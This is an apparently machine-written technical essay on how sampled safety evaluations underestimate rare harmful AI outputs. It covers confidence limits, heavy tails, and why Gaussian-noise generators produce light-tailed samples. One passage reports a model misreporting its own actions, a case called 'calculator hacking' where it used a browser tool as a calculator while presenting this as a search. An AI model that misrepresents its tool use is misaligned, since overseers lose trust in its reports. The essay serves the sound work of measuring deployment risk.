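# Do light-tailed generators under-sample rare harmful AI outputs? Gaussian concentration, extreme value theory and the size of the error

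## What a sampled safety evaluation estimates

A sampled safety evaluation estimates how often an AI system does something harmful. Testers run the system many times, score the outputs and count the harmful ones, and laboratories consider these counts when deciding whether to release a language model. The method works well for common harms, but estimates for rare ones depend on the tail (far end) of a distribution, where data are scarce. Concentration theory shows that a smooth function of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise is almost never far from its typical value. Extreme value theory also covers quantities that take extreme values much more often. If an evaluation's samples come from a Gaussian-like process while real harm has a fatter tail, the count will be too low, possibly by an enormous factor.

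Suppose testers draw 10,000 outputs from a model and find no serious harm, and the deployed model then answers a billion queries. Even if the sampling was flawless, the test result is compatible with anywhere from no serious harms to 300,000 in those billion answers. Both sample size and traffic are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day, so this test is larger than usual and a billion queries is less than a day's traffic. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

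### Inputs, outputs and severity

The count depends on three distributions. The first is over inputs, since users send some inputs more often than others. The second is over the possible outputs for each input, since the model randomly samples its text piece by piece. The third is over severity, a number that a scorer assigns to each output and that is higher for more harmful outputs.

The quantity that matters for a serious harm is the exceedance probability, the chance that severity S is above a stated threshold u. With x for an input and D for the distribution of inputs, it is

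p(u) = average over x from D of P(S > u, given x).

For one fixed x, and with a yes-or-no behaviour in place of the threshold, the term inside the average is the chance that a sampled output for that query shows the behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. The yes-or-no label often comes from applying a threshold to a score. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge that scores outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They object that most evaluations vary the inputs but sample only one or a few outputs for each, although some queries in their own tests gave a harmful output only after 10,000 or more tries.

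Confusing rates per prompt with rates per response makes real disclosures less informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, so 4 in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response.

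A generator is whatever produces the samples that testers count, and it can stand in for any of the three distributions. A program that writes test prompts replaces the distribution of inputs. A simulator can replace part of what determines the outputs. For example, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing a coding agent by replaying old sessions while a second language model imitated the agent's tools. A loss model, or a curve fitted to past scores, replaces the entire severity distribution. In the simplest evaluations, the model under test writes its own outputs, so only the inputs are a substitute. We can't say whether "the generator" has a thin tail without specifying which of these we mean.

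### Light and heavy tails

A severity distribution is light-tailed if its exceedance probability falls at least exponentially fast, meaning that P(S > t) ≤ C·e^(−ct) for some positive constants C and c. It is sub-Gaussian if the fall is at least as fast as some Gaussian's, P(S > t) ≤ C·e^(−ct²), which is a stricter demand. It is heavy-tailed if the fall is slower than every exponential. The main heavy-tailed example is the power law, where P(S > t) shrinks like t raised to a negative power. (The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed too, without being a power law. "Subexponential" is a word to treat with suspicion, since different authors use it for nearly opposite things.)

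The table compares a Gaussian, an exponential and an inverse-square power law, each scaled so that one output in a hundred has severity above 1.

| Severity above | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 1 in 670 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 900 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10^119 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10,000 |

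Testers who draw 10,000 outputs will find about a hundred above severity 1, whichever column describes the true distribution. In a billion queries, the power law produces 100,000 outputs above severity 10, while the other two distributions produce none. This difference can arise only on an open-ended scale, such as money lost or people hurt, because a bounded score, like the judge's 0 to 1, is always sub-Gaussian.

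### The error of a perfect generator

If the generator is exact, each sample is an independent draw from the same distribution as the outputs users will see. For a harm with probability p per output, the chance that n samples contain none is (1 − p)^n. With 10,000 samples, that chance is 37% for a harm of one in ten thousand, 90% for one in a hundred thousand and 99% for one in a million. The same formula applies after release. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That gives an average of one harmful output a day and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

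After a clean run, the upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For n = 10,000 the limit is about 1 in 3,300, which over a billion queries gives the 300,000 harms mentioned above.

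Some authors quote a slightly larger upper limit for the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends and so gives about 3.7/n. The paper applies this interval to the probability that a single fixed prompt produces a harmful output. In its demonstration, a model given the same prompt produced no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). When a run produces no harmful outputs, the interval's lower limit is zero, so the run sets an upper limit on the rate but does not show that the rate is above zero.

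The rule also gives the number of samples needed to establish a given bound. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm's probability is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no harm. If one harm turns up, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. For a 95% chance that a billion queries pass without any harm, p has to be below about 5 in 100 billion. Showing that takes about 58 billion harmless samples, nearly sixty times the traffic itself, and nobody will collect that many by brute force. Kim, Gu and colleagues have the same problem in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* when they try to distinguish a model that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99.999% of the time.

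Small benchmarks can still be useful, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to calling them worthless. At a harm rate of one in a hundred, 299 clean prompts are enough to meet the 5% standard, and AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has more than enough. Kaur also asks how far a clean run should shift belief between two harm rates, p and half of p. If p is one in a hundred, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If p is one in a hundred thousand, the same shift takes about 460,000. If p is one in a million, the same formula shows that 10,000 clean samples change the odds by only half a percent.

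The 3/n limit also assumes that the samples are independent and that the testers fixed their number in advance. Evaluations regularly break both conditions. Ten thousand outputs might come from 400 prompts with 25 outputs each, and outputs from the same prompt resemble each other. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ the correlation within a cluster. With m = 25 and a mild ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, because the formula adjusts variances and a zero count needs a fuller model. In the extreme case, where the prompt alone determines whether harm occurs, there are 400 trials and the upper limit is 0.75%.

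A developer who doesn't fix the number of samples in advance, but recomputes the limit after every batch and stops once it looks good enough, has many chances to get a good result by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives limits that stay valid under this repeated checking. It also bounds the chance that the next output fails in a way nobody has yet seen, which is harder to bound than the rate of a known harm. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions with 538 categories of failure, the procedure needed about 3,000 sessions on average just to certify that this chance was below 10%.

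### Why averages mislead

Estimating average harm instead of counting events gives severe cases their proper weight, but it makes the problem worse. Suppose each output has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harm of size one million and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is 1 per output. In a run of 10,000 samples, the event fails to appear 99% of the time, and the average is zero. In nearly all the remaining runs it appears once, and the average is 100. The estimator is unbiased because its mean over many runs is 1, but no single run gives an estimate near 1.

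Testers can't rely on the error bar either, because they compute the standard error from their data, and when every sample is zero, that estimate is also zero. The true standard error of that average is 10, ten times the mean being estimated. Reducing it to a tenth of the mean would take 100 million samples.

If severity has a known maximum, here one million, the zero-event limit still bounds expected harm at 1,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 300 per output, though this bound is very loose. Without a known maximum, there is no bound. Li and colleagues make the general point that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unbounded damage.

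Smooth distributions behave similarly to the artificial two-valued example when their tails are heavy enough. Outcomes rarer than one in 10,000, which a run of 10,000 samples will often miss, contribute 0.1% of the mean for an exponential distribution, 1% for a pure inverse-square power law and 43% for a power law with exponent 1.1. In the last case, a typical run misses a large share of the harm, and its results give no sign of this.

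### Three causes of a low estimate

A safety evaluation can underestimate the rate of harmful outputs because it uses too few samples, because the generator's tail is too thin, or because the test inputs differ from real ones. All three problems produce a reassuringly low count, but they need very different fixes.

A shortage of samples is the least serious of these problems, because the confidence limit already accounts for it. OpenAI says that its replay method cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments, and that a million-sample run is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Such a run would miss the failure about 90% of the time. The problem can be fixed by drawing more samples, or by sampling in a way that makes the rare event common and then correcting the estimate.

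Drawing more samples does not correct for a generator whose tail is too thin. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that broad classes of generative models produce only light-tailed samples when their random inputs are Gaussian. Suppose real severity follows the power-law column of the table and the generator follows the Gaussian one. A billion samples will contain nothing above severity 10, so the zero-event limit will be 3 in a billion. That limit is correct for the generator, but the real rate is 1 in 10,000, more than 30,000 times higher. Further samples with no events will lower the limit and move it further from the real rate.

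Unrepresentative test inputs can cause the same error even if the model is flawless. Kaur supposes that harm occurs only on a set of inputs that is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of deployment. A test that finds no harm then puts no bound on the rate of harm in deployment, unless a further assumption links the test to deployment. The error can also go the other way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and that a rate measured on those prompts will tend to be too high.

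Williams and colleagues also investigated a large error in one of their own forecasts. They had predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit "calculator hacking" (using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search) in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but after release the rate was 35.2. Their sample was large enough to detect a behaviour that common, so sample size did not explain the error. To test whether unrepresentative prompts did, they replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, and most of the gap remained. The fault lay in the simulated environment, which did not match the real one closely enough. The generator therefore failed in its general fidelity rather than in its tail.

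## Gaussian concentration for Lipschitz functions

A generator can have a thin tail for purely mathematical reasons. Suppose it draws n independent standard normal numbers, which form a vector Z, and the severity of its output is a function f of Z. If f never rises too steeply, a theorem from the 1970s puts a very low limit on how common high severities can be.

The steepness condition is that f is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L

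|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖x − y‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function it is the steepest slope found anywhere. A weighted sum of the inputs has L equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The largest coordinate of x has L = 1, and so does the distance of x from the origin.

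### The bound and its size

Write Φ(s) for the probability that a single standard normal number is at most s, so that 1 − Φ(s) is the chance of exceeding s. Let M be a median of f(Z), a value that f(Z) has at least an even chance of reaching and at least an even chance of not exceeding. Then for every t > 0,

P(f(Z) ≥ M + t) ≤ 1 − Φ(t/L).

The probability that f(Z) exceeds its median by at least t is no greater than the probability that L times a standard normal variable exceeds t. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012) point out in *Concentration inequalities* that this bound can't be improved in general, because the function (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n, which has L = 1, meets it exactly at every t.

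The table gives the upper limit on the chance that severity exceeds its median by t or more.

| t | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 161 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 3.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6.3 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 × 10^88 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 |

The limit depends only on the ratio t/L and is very sensitive to it. At t = 10, doubling L from 1 to 2 raises the limit by a factor of about 4 × 10^16, so the theorem is of little practical use to someone who knows L only roughly. L is also a worst case, set by the function's steepest slope even if Z almost never lands there.

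Papers on machine learning more often quote a version centred on the mean:

P(|f(Z) − E f(Z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

The factor of 2 is there because this version covers deviations in both directions. It is easier to calculate with but weaker. At t = 5L it allows 1 in 134,000, whereas the median version, applied to both tails, allows 1 in 1.7 million. At t = L it gives 1.2, which is no limit at all. (The exponent is easy to get wrong. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, print it as −2t²/L². For a single normal number and t = 2, that would allow deviations only 0.07% of the time, when the true figure is 4.6%.)

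### Proof by enlarging a set

The median version follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson published in 1974 and Christer Borell published independently in 1975. The Gaussian measure of a set A is the probability that Z lands in A, and A_r is the set of all points less than a distance r from A. The inequality, as stated in Latała's *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, is that if A has Gaussian measure Φ(a), then A_r has measure at least Φ(a + r).

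A half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows by exactly this minimum. Enlarging the set where x₁ < a by r gives the set where x₁ < a + r, which has measure Φ(a + r). Other shapes grow faster. In one dimension, the half-line below 0 and the interval from −0.674 to 0.674 both have measure one half. When both expand by 1, the half-line reaches 84.1% and the interval reaches 90.6%, because it grows at both ends. For ordinary volume instead of Gaussian measure, balls grow slowest.

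The half-spaces come from an older theorem that, among regions of a sphere with a given area, round caps grow least. The first few coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions become independent standard normals as N grows, and in this limit a cap turns into a half-space. Both original proofs took this route, according to *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014). Sergey Bobkov later found an elementary proof that starts from a single coin flip and reaches the Gaussian through the central limit theorem.

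The concentration bound follows from the inequality. Let A be the set of inputs where f is at most M. Because M is a median, A has measure at least 1/2 = Φ(0), so A_r has measure at least Φ(r). Each point x in A_r is less than r away from some point y in A. Moving from y to x raises f by less than Lr, so f(x) is below M + Lr. Taking r = t/L, severity can reach M + t only outside A_r, a region of measure at most 1 − Φ(t/L). The same argument applied to −f bounds the lower tail.

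Nothing here requires starting from the median. Suppose that one output in 100 has severity above u. The set where f is at most u then has measure 0.99, which is Φ(2.33), and the argument gives

P(f(Z) ≥ u + t) ≤ 1 − Φ(2.33 + t/L).

Severities above u + 2.43L therefore occur at most once in a million outputs. This form suits testers better, because they can measure the one-in-a-hundred level directly and need the theorem only for the part of the tail they cannot sample.

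The mean version needs another argument. Integrating the median bound shows that the mean and median differ by at most L/√(2π), about 0.4L, but swapping one for the other at that cost would spoil the constant. Boucheron and colleagues use a method credited to Ira Herbst instead. Shift f so that its mean is zero, and let F(λ) be the average of exp(λf(Z)). An inequality for Gaussian measure (the logarithmic Sobolev inequality) gives

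λF′(λ) − F(λ)·log F(λ) ≤ (λ²L²/2)·F(λ).

Dividing by λ²F(λ) turns the left side into the derivative of (log F(λ))/λ, and integrating from zero gives log F(λ) ≤ λ²L²/2. A normal variable with standard deviation L satisfies this with equality. Markov's inequality then shows that P(f(Z) ≥ t) is at most exp(λ²L²/2 − λt) for every positive λ. The bound is smallest at λ = t/L², where it equals exp(−t²/(2L²)). Adding the same bound for −f gives the factor of 2.

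### Why the number of inputs drops out

Neither bound contains n, so a function of a million random numbers has the same limit as a function of one with the same L. A cruder argument gives a limit that grows with n, because f(Z) differs from f(0) by at most L‖Z‖, and ‖Z‖ is close to √n. With 10,000 inputs, that argument puts no useful limit on deviations smaller than about 100L, whereas the theorem limits the probability of a deviation of at least 5L to one in 3.5 million on each side.

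In the geometric proof, n disappears because the worst case is a half-space, and whether a point lies in a half-space depends only on its position along one direction. *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (Tel Aviv University lecture notes, 2005) expresses the same fact in terms of functions. For every 1-Lipschitz function of n normal numbers, some 1-Lipschitz function of a single normal number has exactly the same distribution.

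A calculation in the notes helps explain this. Two independent draws x and y are typically about √(2n) apart, so f could differ between them by L√(2n) if its slope pointed along the whole path. For most pairs it doesn't, because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The arc x·cos α + y·sin α runs from x to y as α goes from 0 to π/2. At every point on it, the velocity is a standard Gaussian vector independent of the position. The velocity's component along the slope of f is therefore a standard normal variable times the steepness of f, and its average size is at most L√(2/π), about 0.8L. Integrating over the arc shows that the average absolute difference between f(x) and f(y) is at most L√(π/2), about 1.25L, for any number of inputs.

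The number of inputs can still affect the spread through L. The plain sum of n inputs has L = √n, so its spread grows with √n. The number of inputs can also shift the centre. For a million inputs, the distance of Z from the origin is close to 1,000, while for one input it is usually below 2. The theorem limits only the spread around the centre. For any function with L = 1, at least 99% of draws fall within 2.6 of some fixed value.

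### Correlated inputs

Real generators may use Gaussian noise whose components have different variances or move together. Such noise has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and we can write it as μ + AZ, where Z is standard and A is the square root of Σ. The severity is then f(μ + AZ), which is a function of standard noise again. Multiplication by A stretches distances by at most the square root of Σ's largest eigenvalue, which is the standard deviation of the noise in its most variable direction. Both bounds therefore hold with L replaced by

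L·√(largest eigenvalue of Σ).

For independent components with standard deviation 3, L becomes 3L. Correlation can have a much larger effect. With 100 components of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the largest eigenvalue is 50.5 and L grows by a factor of 7.1. For a function with L = 1, the upper bound on the probability of exceeding the median by 5 then rises from 1 in 3.5 million to 24%.

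That replacement always gives a valid bound, but sometimes a loose one, because f may be insensitive to the direction in which the noise varies most. This happens when f is the largest of the 100 correlated components. Boucheron and colleagues show that the maximum of jointly Gaussian variables concentrates as if L were the largest individual standard deviation, here 1, however the variables correlate. Using the steepness of the combined function f(μ + AZ) directly restores the limit of 1 in 3.5 million.

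Gaussian concentration also applies to generators with several outputs. Tam and Dunson state the general-covariance bound for a network with p outputs, measured along any fixed direction, and the scale in their bound grows with √p. This factor is unnecessary because projecting the outputs onto one direction cannot increase distances, so the projection has the same L as the network. The extra factor does not affect their conclusion that the tails are light, but it would loosen numerical limits.

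### Noise that is not Gaussian

The bound weakens when the noise has fatter tails than a Gaussian. A broad class of alternatives is log-concave noise, whose density has a concave logarithm. It includes the Gaussian, the two-sided exponential (Laplace) distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. For this class Tam and Dunson prove an exponential bound,

P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t/C),

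where X is the noise and C is proportional to L. An exponential rate is the most that we can expect, because the simplest function, f(x) = x, passes the tail of the noise on unchanged. A Laplace variable with variance 1 exceeds 5 about once in 2,400 draws and exceeds 10 about once in 2.8 million. For the standard normal those figures were one in 3.5 million and one in 1.3 × 10^23. The tail remains light, so a Lipschitz generator with this noise still cannot produce a power law.

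The constant C also depends on how easily a cut with a small boundary can divide the noise distribution into two large parts, as measured by Cheeger's constant. This brings back some dependence on the number of inputs, n, but known results limit it to a power of the logarithm of n when the noise has the same variance in every direction. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture implies that even this dependence is unnecessary.

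Some log-concave noise concentrates as well as Gaussian noise. For noise with density e^(−U(x)), Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, gives a Gaussian-type bound whenever U curves upwards at a rate of at least κ in every direction (κ = 1 for the standard Gaussian). The bound has L/√κ in place of L and an unspecified constant. Uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 don't meet this condition, because their density is flat, but they concentrate just as well. Applying Φ to a standard normal number produces a uniform one, and the slope of Φ is never more than 0.4, so an L-Lipschitz function of independent uniform numbers is a 0.4L-Lipschitz function of independent standard normal ones.

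Sub-Gaussian tails alone do not guarantee a bound that is independent of the number of inputs, n. Suppose a coin toss sets all n inputs to zero if it lands heads and to independent standard normal numbers if it lands tails. Every fixed weighted sum of these inputs has tails no fatter than a Gaussian's. But the distance from the origin, a function with L = 1, is 0 half the time and about √n the other half. With 10,000 inputs, the two values are 0 and about 100. The gap grows with n, so no bound that ignores n can hold.

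Independence alone does not guarantee the Gaussian bound. Take 10,000 fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let f be the distance to the nearest sequence whose sum is zero or less. This f has L = 1 and median 0. About 16% of the time, the sum is 100 or more. At least 50 coins must then change sign to bring the sum to zero or less, so f is at least 2√50, or about 14. For Gaussian noise, the theorem would limit the probability of a deviation that large to roughly 1 in 10^44. Vershynin includes a result by Michel Talagrand that gives a dimension-free bound for independent bounded inputs when f is convex, but the distance in this example is not convex.

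For sub-Gaussian noise in general, a bound still holds, but it depends on n. When the inputs are independent and lie between −1 and 1, changing one of them moves f by at most 2L, and the bounded differences inequality in Boucheron and colleagues' book gives the bound 2·exp(−t²/(2nL²)). The tail is still sub-Gaussian for any fixed n, but its scale is now L√n instead of L. For 10,000 inputs, that is a hundred times larger, and the bound may be too weak to be useful to a tester.

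### Three limits of the theorem

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the generator's tail. The true tail may be much thinner, so 1 − Φ(t/L) is not an estimate of how often the generator produces severe outputs. A generator that always produces the same output satisfies the bound for every L. The largest of n standard normal numbers has L = 1, yet the Tel Aviv University notes show that its spread shrinks towards zero as n grows.

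It also gives no information about the real distribution, because Z, f and L all describe the generator and would be the same whether real severities followed a Gaussian or a power law.

The theorem does not apply to discontinuous functions. If severity is zero when a normal number is below 3 and one million otherwise, no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and severity reaches a million about once in 740 draws. Continuity isn't enough either. The function 1/(1 − Φ(x)) is smooth, but its slope grows without limit, and applying it to a normal number gives a severity that exceeds s with probability exactly 1/s, which is a power law. Applying a suitable function to a single normal number can produce any distribution on the real line, so the light tail depends on the Lipschitz condition as much as on the Gaussian noise.

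A function can satisfy the condition but be so steep that the theorem's limit is too weak to be useful. If we replace the jump at 3 with a ramp that climbs from zero to a million over a width of 0.001, the function becomes Lipschitz, with L equal to a billion. The theorem now applies, but it only limits the probability of reaching a severity of one million to just under 50%.

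## Which generative models have light tails

Most neural networks that turn Gaussian noise into samples are Lipschitz, so Gaussian concentration gives their outputs light tails. Four kinds of model work this way. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a vector of noise into a sample in one pass, and developers train it with a loss that compares its samples with real data. The decoder of a variational autoencoder also maps noise to a sample, and often adds a little more Gaussian noise at the end. A normalizing flow is an invertible function of the noise, which lets developers calculate the probability density of any output. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually over many steps. (Language models pick their words from a list, so they need separate treatment.)

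### Why finite networks are Lipschitz

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector and applies an activation function to each coordinate. The multiplication stretches distances by at most the matrix's largest singular value. Common activation functions such as tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, add no further stretching because their slopes never exceed 1. The Lipschitz constant of a network built from these layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is finite when the number of layers is finite.

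Tam and Dunson prove this for every feed-forward network with finite depth, width and weights and Lipschitz activation functions, and note that it extends to common additions such as pooling and batch normalization. By Gaussian concentration, the network's output is therefore sub-Gaussian in every direction, on a scale that depends on L but not on the number of outputs. More training data or a larger network may raise L but cannot produce a power-law tail.

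Testers care about severity rather than the raw output, so the tail that matters to them also depends on the scorer. If two outputs at distance d never differ in severity by more than Kd, then severity is a Lipschitz function of the generator's input with constant at most KL, where L is the generator's own Lipschitz constant, and the bound still holds with KL in place of L. If the model generates the logarithm of a loss and the scorer exponentiates it, severity can have a heavy tail even though the output has a light one.

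The theorem can still apply when a variational autoencoder adds Gaussian noise to its decoder's output, because the noise counts as more input. But some decoders also set the noise's standard deviation to the exponential of a network's output. Multiplying noise by an unbounded exponential is not a Lipschitz operation, so the theorem doesn't cover these decoders either.

Noise with a bounded range gives an even thinner tail. A Lipschitz function maps a bounded region to a bounded region, so a generator fed uniform random numbers has a largest possible output, as Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pareto GAN*. They trained such a GAN on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions. The Cauchy is a bell-shaped distribution whose probability of exceeding t shrinks only like 1/t, so slowly that it has no mean. Every sample they generated lay between −15 and 15. Noise drawn uniformly from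 a sphere, which some autoencoders use, is also bounded, and Tam and Dunson also prove a sub-Gaussian bound for this case.

These results are compatible with theorems showing that large enough networks can approximate any distribution, because those theorems concern an infinite limit, as Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2022) explain in *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows*. Mixtures of Gaussians can approximate a heavy-tailed distribution as closely as we like, although every finite mixture has a light tail. Two distributions count as close when they match on nearly all of the probability, so they can still differ by an enormous factor far from the centre.

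### Normalizing flows

Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues proved the light-tail theorem for flows before Tam and Dunson's work. Their paper, *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2020), shows that a Lipschitz function of light-tailed noise always has a light tail. A function T with Lipschitz constant L grows at most linearly, so |T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L‖z‖. The average of exp(λT(Z)) is therefore at most a constant times the average of exp(λL‖Z‖). For light-tailed noise, the second average is finite when λ is small enough, so Markov's inequality gives an exponential bound on the tail of T(Z).

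Many popular flows, including Real-NVP and Glow, consist of steps that leave one part of the input alone and rescale and shift the rest. With two inputs, a step is

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = σ(z₁)·z₂ + μ(z₁),

where small networks compute σ and μ. Jaini and colleagues show that the output has a light tail if σ is bounded and μ is Lipschitz. Liang and colleagues list the same conditions as enough to make the step itself Lipschitz, which is slightly too strong. The slope with respect to z₁ contains the term σ′(z₁)·z₂, and this grows without limit as z₂ grows. The step still grows at most linearly, so the light tail stands. The bound that ignores the number of inputs does not follow, because it needs a true Lipschitz constant.

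In the original Real-NVP design, σ is the exponential of a network's output, so it can be unbounded and produce heavier tails. Jaini and colleagues found that this made training unstable on heavy-tailed data. Implementations commonly restore the light tail by passing the network's output through a bounded function such as tanh.

They tested a bounded Real-NVP on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. For a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding a large t shrinks like t^(−ν). Setting ν = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, and a large ν is almost Gaussian. They compared tails by estimating the tail index ξ, which is 1/a for a power law t^(−a) and zero for a Gaussian. The estimate was 0.81 for the data and 0.15 for both the Gaussian noise and the fitted flow, so the flow had kept the tail of its noise. The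 true values are 0.5 for the data and 0 for the noise, so these estimates are useful only for comparison. On test data, the average log-likelihoods of the true and fitted densities differed by only 0.13, which shows that a model can score well on a standard measure of fit even when its tail is too light.

Liang and colleagues make the theorem more precise by accounting for how fast a tail falls. If the probability that the noise exceeds t falls like exp(−αt^p), a Lipschitz function of the noise can change α but cannot lower p. A Gaussian has p = 2 and an exponential distribution has p = 1, so a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise cannot produce even an exponential tail.

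They also cover polynomials, which are not Lipschitz. The probability that the cube of a standard normal number exceeds t falls roughly like exp(−t^(2/3)/2). This is slower than any exponential, so the cube is heavy-tailed, but it is faster than any power law. No polynomial can turn Gaussian noise into a power law. In a test by Jaini and colleagues, a polynomial flow did reproduce the heavy tail. This is possible under the corollary, but only over a limited range of values.

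Huster and colleagues both bound the tail of a GAN's output and describe its shape. A ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so along any straight line it is eventually linear. With one normal input, the far tail of the output is therefore a shifted and scaled Gaussian tail, unless the output is bounded. Oriol and Miot extend part of this to any Lipschitz function and any number of inputs, proving that if the output has a tail index, it is zero or negative. This also follows from Gaussian concentration, because a positive index would mean a power-law tail, which eventually exceeds any sub-Gaussian bound.

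### Diffusion as a single function

Diffusion models look like an exception at first, because most of them add fresh noise while they work. In the standard sampler, X_T is pure Gaussian noise and each step computes

X_(k−1) = (X_k − c_k·f(X_k, k))/√α_k + σ_k·ε_k,

where f is a network that estimates the noise in X_k, ε_k is a new vector of standard normal numbers, and c_k, α_k and σ_k are fixed constants. The last step adds no noise. The finished sample X₀ is not a function of X_T alone, since two runs from the same X_T give different results.

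Tam and Dunson solve this by treating all the noise, X_T and every ε_k, as one long input. Once these numbers are fixed, the sampler is deterministic. Each step is Lipschitz, so the whole chain is too, with a constant no larger than the product of the steps' constants. Sampling a small colour image of 3,072 numbers in 1,000 steps uses about three million normal numbers as input. Gaussian concentration does not depend on the number of inputs, so this length does not by itself weaken the tail bound, and the output is sub-Gaussian.

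Flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, moves the initial noise along a velocity field computed by a network. If the network is Lipschitz and the sampler takes a fixed number of steps, each step is Lipschitz too, and the same conclusion holds.

### What fitted generators missed

To see whether this matters in practice, Tam and Dunson drew 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution and trained several GANs and a diffusion model on them. About one point in 100 from this distribution lies more than 100 units from the centre, and the furthest of 10,000 usually lies more than 10,000 units away. A four-layer GAN with 64 normal inputs matched the centre of the data well, but its 10,000 samples contained no outlying values. The diffusion model and GANs with other depths and numbers of inputs gave the same result. They could not compare a variational autoencoder because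 its training failed to converge even at extremely small learning rates.

They repeated the test on real data, the daily returns of the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index over 4,096 days from January 2008 to April 2024. A GAN of the same size reproduced the correlation between the two indices, but its large gains and losses were much smaller than the real ones. A user who checked only the typical days and the correlation would have missed this error.

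The light-tail theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. It rules out a power law that continues for ever, but a Lipschitz function can follow one as far as the data go. Applying 1/(1 − Φ(x)) to a normal number gives a severity that exceeds s with probability 1/s. Replacing the curve above severity 10,000 with a straight line that keeps the slope at that point, about 40,000, makes the function Lipschitz. Severities still follow the power law exactly up to 10,000, which one draw in 10,000 exceeds.

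Beyond it, one draw in a million should exceed a severity of a million, but the straight line reaches only 51,000. One draw in a billion should exceed a billion, but the line reaches only 100,000. A generator of this kind would pass every test on 10,000 samples and still underestimate the one-in-a-billion severity by a factor of 10,000.

The fitted GANs did worse than this, missing outliers in their own training data. Training is a likely cause, since Huster and colleagues show that common GAN losses break down on such data. For example, the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and it can be infinite when the distributions have no mean. Estimates of its gradient from small batches then become unstable. A better training method could therefore improve a Gaussian generator within the range of its data, but not indefinitely beyond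 it.

### How loose the bound can be

The limit's tightness depends on L, but Tam and Dunson give no values of L for the networks they trained. The constants in their proofs come from multiplying over layers or steps, so they grow very quickly.

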